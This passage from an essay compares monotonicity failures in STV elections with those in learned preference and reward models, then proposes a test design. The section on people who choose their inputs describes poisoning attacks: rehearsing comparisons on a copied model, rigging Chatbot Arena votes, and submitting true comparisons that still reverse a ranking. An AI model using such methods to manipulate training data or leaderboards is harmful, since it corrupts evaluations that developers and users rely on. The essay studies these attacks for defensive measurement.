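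Near-ties do make a model's reversals less serious. A candidate who loses by one vote loses the whole seat, but a user who gets the second-best of two almost equally good answers loses very little. For this reason, Dai and Fleisig suggest that principles for preference learning should apply only to differences above some margin. Many of the extra failures that near-ties cause in a model may involve differences too small for users to notice.

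### People who choose their inputs

Parties could hardly exploit a monotonicity failure under STV. They can't test a change on the actual ballots beforehand, so they would need extremely accurate polls, as well as control over a few specific voters. Someone who wants to manipulate a learned model may be much better informed. If the data and a similar model are public, an attacker can train a copy with an added comparison and see the effect before submitting that comparison to the real system.

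Attacks on leaderboards show that the threat is realistic. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. In another study they cite, researchers could accurately tell which model had written a response, which would let an attacker vote for or against a chosen model whenever it appeared.

Those attacks work even when the scoring is monotonic, because the rigged votes help or harm the models as intended. Shared features would allow a less obvious attack. In the earlier example about jargon, an attacker who wanted *a* to lose first place could report that *a* is better than *b*. If that report is true, a reviewer looking for dishonest votes would have no reason to reject it.

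Bareilles and colleagues worry that failures of this kind may also encourage ordinary annotators to misreport their preferences. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic behavior less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores instead of one winner. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems. Their view seems right for paid annotators who judge the pairs they are given and never see the scores, but it is less reassuring for open platforms, where people can submit many judgments and watch the ranking change.

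When someone chooses inputs on purpose, the result of a search for failures is the more relevant figure. But the Scottish search shows how often STV elections contain a weakness that could be found, so a developer can't use its result to judge how exposed a reward model is.

### How much weight to give the elections

In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs 100 tests, each of which adds one comparison favoring the response currently ranked first to a model's training data and then retrains the model. That response loses first place in 40 of the tests. The researcher wants to combine this result with the Scottish rate of 23 upward failures in 1,079 elections.

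A standard Bayesian method treats the election record as if it were a number of earlier tests of the same model. If *w* is that number, the estimated failure rate is

(*w* × 23/1,079 + 40) ÷ (*w* + 100)

Everything except *w* is known.

| Weight given to the elections (*w*) | Estimated failure rate of the model |
|---|---|
| 0 tests | 40% |
| 20 tests | 34% |
| 100 tests | 21% |
| 1,079 tests | 5% |

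If each Scottish election counts as much as one direct test of the model, the model's estimated failure rate is about 5 percent, even though it failed 40 percent of its tests. If the whole election record counts as only 20 tests, the estimate is about 34 percent.

In this example, the 40 reversals in 100 tests show that full weight is a mistake. Using full weight means being nearly certain beforehand that the model's rate is between about 1.4 and 3 percent, which should produce only two or three reversals. A result of five reversals would be harder to interpret. The estimate would be 2.4 percent at full weight and 4.5 percent at a weight of 20, and the researcher could not easily rule out either, because five or more reversals would occur about 6 percent of the time even if the true rate were 2.1 percent.

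To decide how much weight to give the election record when predicting a new model's failure rate, researchers would need failure rates from several other models. The record should get a large weight if most of those rates were close to 2 percent, and almost none if they ranged from zero to 40 percent. Counting more Scottish wards, even another 10,000, would measure the Scottish rate more precisely but would not show how closely models resemble wards.

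Election data give reason not to rely fully on the overall Scottish rate even for other elections. In Miller's English data, an upward failure was possible in about a third of the contests in which all three candidates had more than a quarter of the vote. A prediction based on the Scottish rate would have been too low by a factor of about 15. It would be odd to trust that rate more for learned models, where the rule, the inputs and the event are all different.

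For some models, the election rate should not affect the estimate. When each outcome has its own Bradley–Terry score, the failure rate is provably zero, so a reversal in a test would indicate a mistake in the code or an optimizer that stopped too early.

### A direct test

A researcher could measure the missing rate for learned models directly, starting with a fixed set of options, such as 1,000 prompts with eight responses each. A reward model can score all eight responses to a prompt. For a language model, the researcher could compare the probabilities of the eight responses, which avoids searching everything the model might write.

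The researcher would next train the model several times with different random seeds and note which response to each prompt usually ranks first. They would then pick another response to the same prompt at random and add one comparison in which the top-ranked response beats it. Ideally, this comparison would come from a real person's judgment, because an invented one might favor a response that people don't prefer.

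The researcher should decide how to choose the comparisons before seeing any results. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the scores RLHF learns depend on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A comes first if the data include only the first two pairs, but B comes first if they include only the last two. A different way of choosing pairs could therefore produce a different failure rate from the same people and the same model.

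Each retrained model needs a matched control that starts from the same seed and trains on the shared comparisons in the same order. The control could replace the added comparison with one from an unrelated prompt, so that the two data sets are the same size. Even then, a tiny difference early in training can grow, and the winner may change for reasons unrelated to the added support. Repeating each pair of runs with, say, ten seeds would help. A comparison has backfired if the response it favors ranks first less often when the comparison is included, by more than chance would explain.

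The results should be broken down by margin, the winner's lead over the second-placed response before the addition. A single overall figure would hide a contrast like the one in Scotland, where failures were common in close contests and almost absent in the rest. With the breakdown, a developer could ignore reversals between responses that were practically tied and look at how often a clear winner lost.

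If none of 300 independent tests produced a reversal, a researcher could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about 1 percent. Estimating a rate of 2 percent to within one percentage point would take around 750 tests. Tests that share most of their training data aren't fully independent, so it would be better to spread them over several data sets. All this would require thousands of training runs, so small reward models are a more practical place to start than large language models.

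Running the same procedure on separate Bradley–Terry scores would be a useful check. These scores can't fail monotonicity, so any lost wins would mean there is an error in the experiment.

A search for harmful comparisons should be a second experiment, reported separately. With eight responses to a prompt, the winner can beat only seven others, so a researcher could test adding each of those wins one at a time. For larger additions, the researcher could adapt the influence estimates that Huang and colleagues used on leaderboards. Their check of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer. Retraining a neural network would take far longer, and the estimates would be less reliable for neural networks.

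The researcher could then report the share of prompts for which some set of up to one, ten or a hundred supporting comparisons makes the winner lose. That share would be the closest equivalent of the 2.1 percent in Scotland, although the Scottish figure has no size limit. An election figure comparable to the first experiment would require rerunning the Scottish counts with new supporters drawn at random, as in the Perth calculation.
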